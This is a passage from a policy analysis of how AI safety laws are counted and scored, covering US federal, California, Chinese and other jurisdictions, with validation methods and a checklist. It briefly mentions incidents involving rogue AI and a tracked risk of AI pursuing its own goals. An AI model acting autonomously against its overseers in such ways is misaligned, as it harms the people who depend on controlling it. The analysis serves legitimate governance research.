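A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. It calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. Counting the code only as a voluntary measure would miss the binding law behind it.

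US federal action has mostly bypassed Congress, so a count of bills misses both the testing agreements with developers, which are voluntary, and the June export control directive, which was binding. The directive cut off access to a model, which no state frontier law can do.

California has also acted without a new statute. In September 2026, after several incidents involving rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These steps have some expected value, but they get no score for binding effect until the standards apply to companies.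 Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could drop the plans.

Decisions about how to carry out an existing law matter too, but a bill count leaves them out. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

China has required security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services since 2023. Those rules are binding, but they deal mainly with content, so their relevance to catastrophic risk is low.

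In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it passed, a state index might drop to 0 even though companies would face stronger rules than any state has enacted.

### Checking the pattern against other studies

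The scores above come from one rubric and a small set of laws, so it helps to look for the same pattern in data that other people collected. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted. For each of 24 risks, they recorded how many documents mention it and how many have "good coverage", meaning that they describe specific governance measures, usually in a paragraph or more. Three of the risks are close to catastrophic risk:

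| Risk | Documents that mention it | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| **These three** | **273** | **98** |
| **All 24 risks** | **2,628** | **796** |

(A document that mentions several risks counts once for each.)

Requiring good coverage cuts the count for the three risks by 64 percent, from 273 to 98. Their share of the total rises slightly, from 10.4 to 12.3 percent. The count also fell and the share also rose for the state laws, but the rise in share is far smaller here because good coverage doesn't measure legal force or whom a document binds.

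The remaining 98 also include documents that never took effect. Among the documents in the underlying database that would create enforceable duties, MIT found that 43 percent were enacted and 46 percent were defunct. At that rate, about 42 of the 98 would be in force.

Evidence from other countries supports the conclusion about the level. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

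Schwab and colleagues also record confirmed absences, so a blank in their data means they looked and found nothing. In most bill trackers, a blank could also mean that nobody checked the subject.

### Testing whether the weights are right

**Agreement between coders.** Double scoring with the rubric needs enough examples of the subject being studied. The project behind Hung and colleagues' data compared language models with expert reviewers on six documents before using one model to classify the rest. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38 of the 684 federal documents, so six chosen at random would include an average of 0.33 such documents. A test that small can't show how well the model recognises that risk.

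If a law's score is meaningful, companies should change what they do after it takes effect. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they test for these capabilities, so the number should rise in later editions. Comparing the developers it covers with those it doesn't would help to rule out other causes. Whether companies publish safety frameworks is a poorer test because most leading developers already had one.

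**Lobbying.** Companies should fight harder against bills that would constrain them more. The analyst can rank bills by content score and by the number of organisations that formally opposed them, then calculate the rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose both lists rank five bills in the same order, except that two neighbours trade places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. A random ordering would give a correlation at least this high in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4 percent of the time.

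The score must describe the version of the bill that lobbyists opposed. SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Comparing the final text's score with opposition to the earlier text would make it look as if a weak law had provoked a strong reaction. Lobbying also reflects a rule's cost to companies, which can be high even if the rule does little for safety.

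CSIS groups frontier bills by how many kinds of organisation they bind. SB 1047 covered developers, computing providers and auditors. Illinois's SB 315 covers developers and auditors, and SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. The rubric's scores follow the same order, with 16 for SB 1047, 8.0 for SB 315, and 6.4 each for SB 53 and RAISE. This agreement is encouraging but partly expected, because the rubric awards points for audits and for duties on computing providers.

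A better test would be to ask experts who haven't seen the rubric which of two laws would change companies' behavior more. Twenty laws make 190 pairs, so ten experts could cover them all by judging 19 each.

Whether raw counts overstate the total depends on how strong the laws are, not on how much they are needed. Hung and colleagues compared their federal documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any group of risks mention finance. That gap may mean policymakers are neglecting finance, but it wouldn't show that anyone had scored the documents wrongly.

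### A checklist for someone else's index

1. **What does it measure, and on what date?** An index of attention can't answer a question about legal duties, and a 2025 score for Colorado's law is now wrong.
2. **What is in the denominator?** The same two laws are 0.9, 1.5 or 7.4 percent of the 2025 total, depending on the list.
3. **Do weakening amendments, companion bills and studies count as new rules?**
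4. **Does it treat a state law as covering the whole country?**
5. **What happens without the top two or three items?** If the conclusion disappears, read those laws before citing the index.
6. **Did the author publish every score, a range for the total and the agreement between coders?**
7. **Are a few entries correct?** Compare them with the statutes. CSIS, for example, gives Illinois developers 15 days to report most incidents, while Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) correctly gives 72 hours.
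8. **What does it leave out?** An index of state bills omits the EU's rules, federal directives and lawsuits under older laws.
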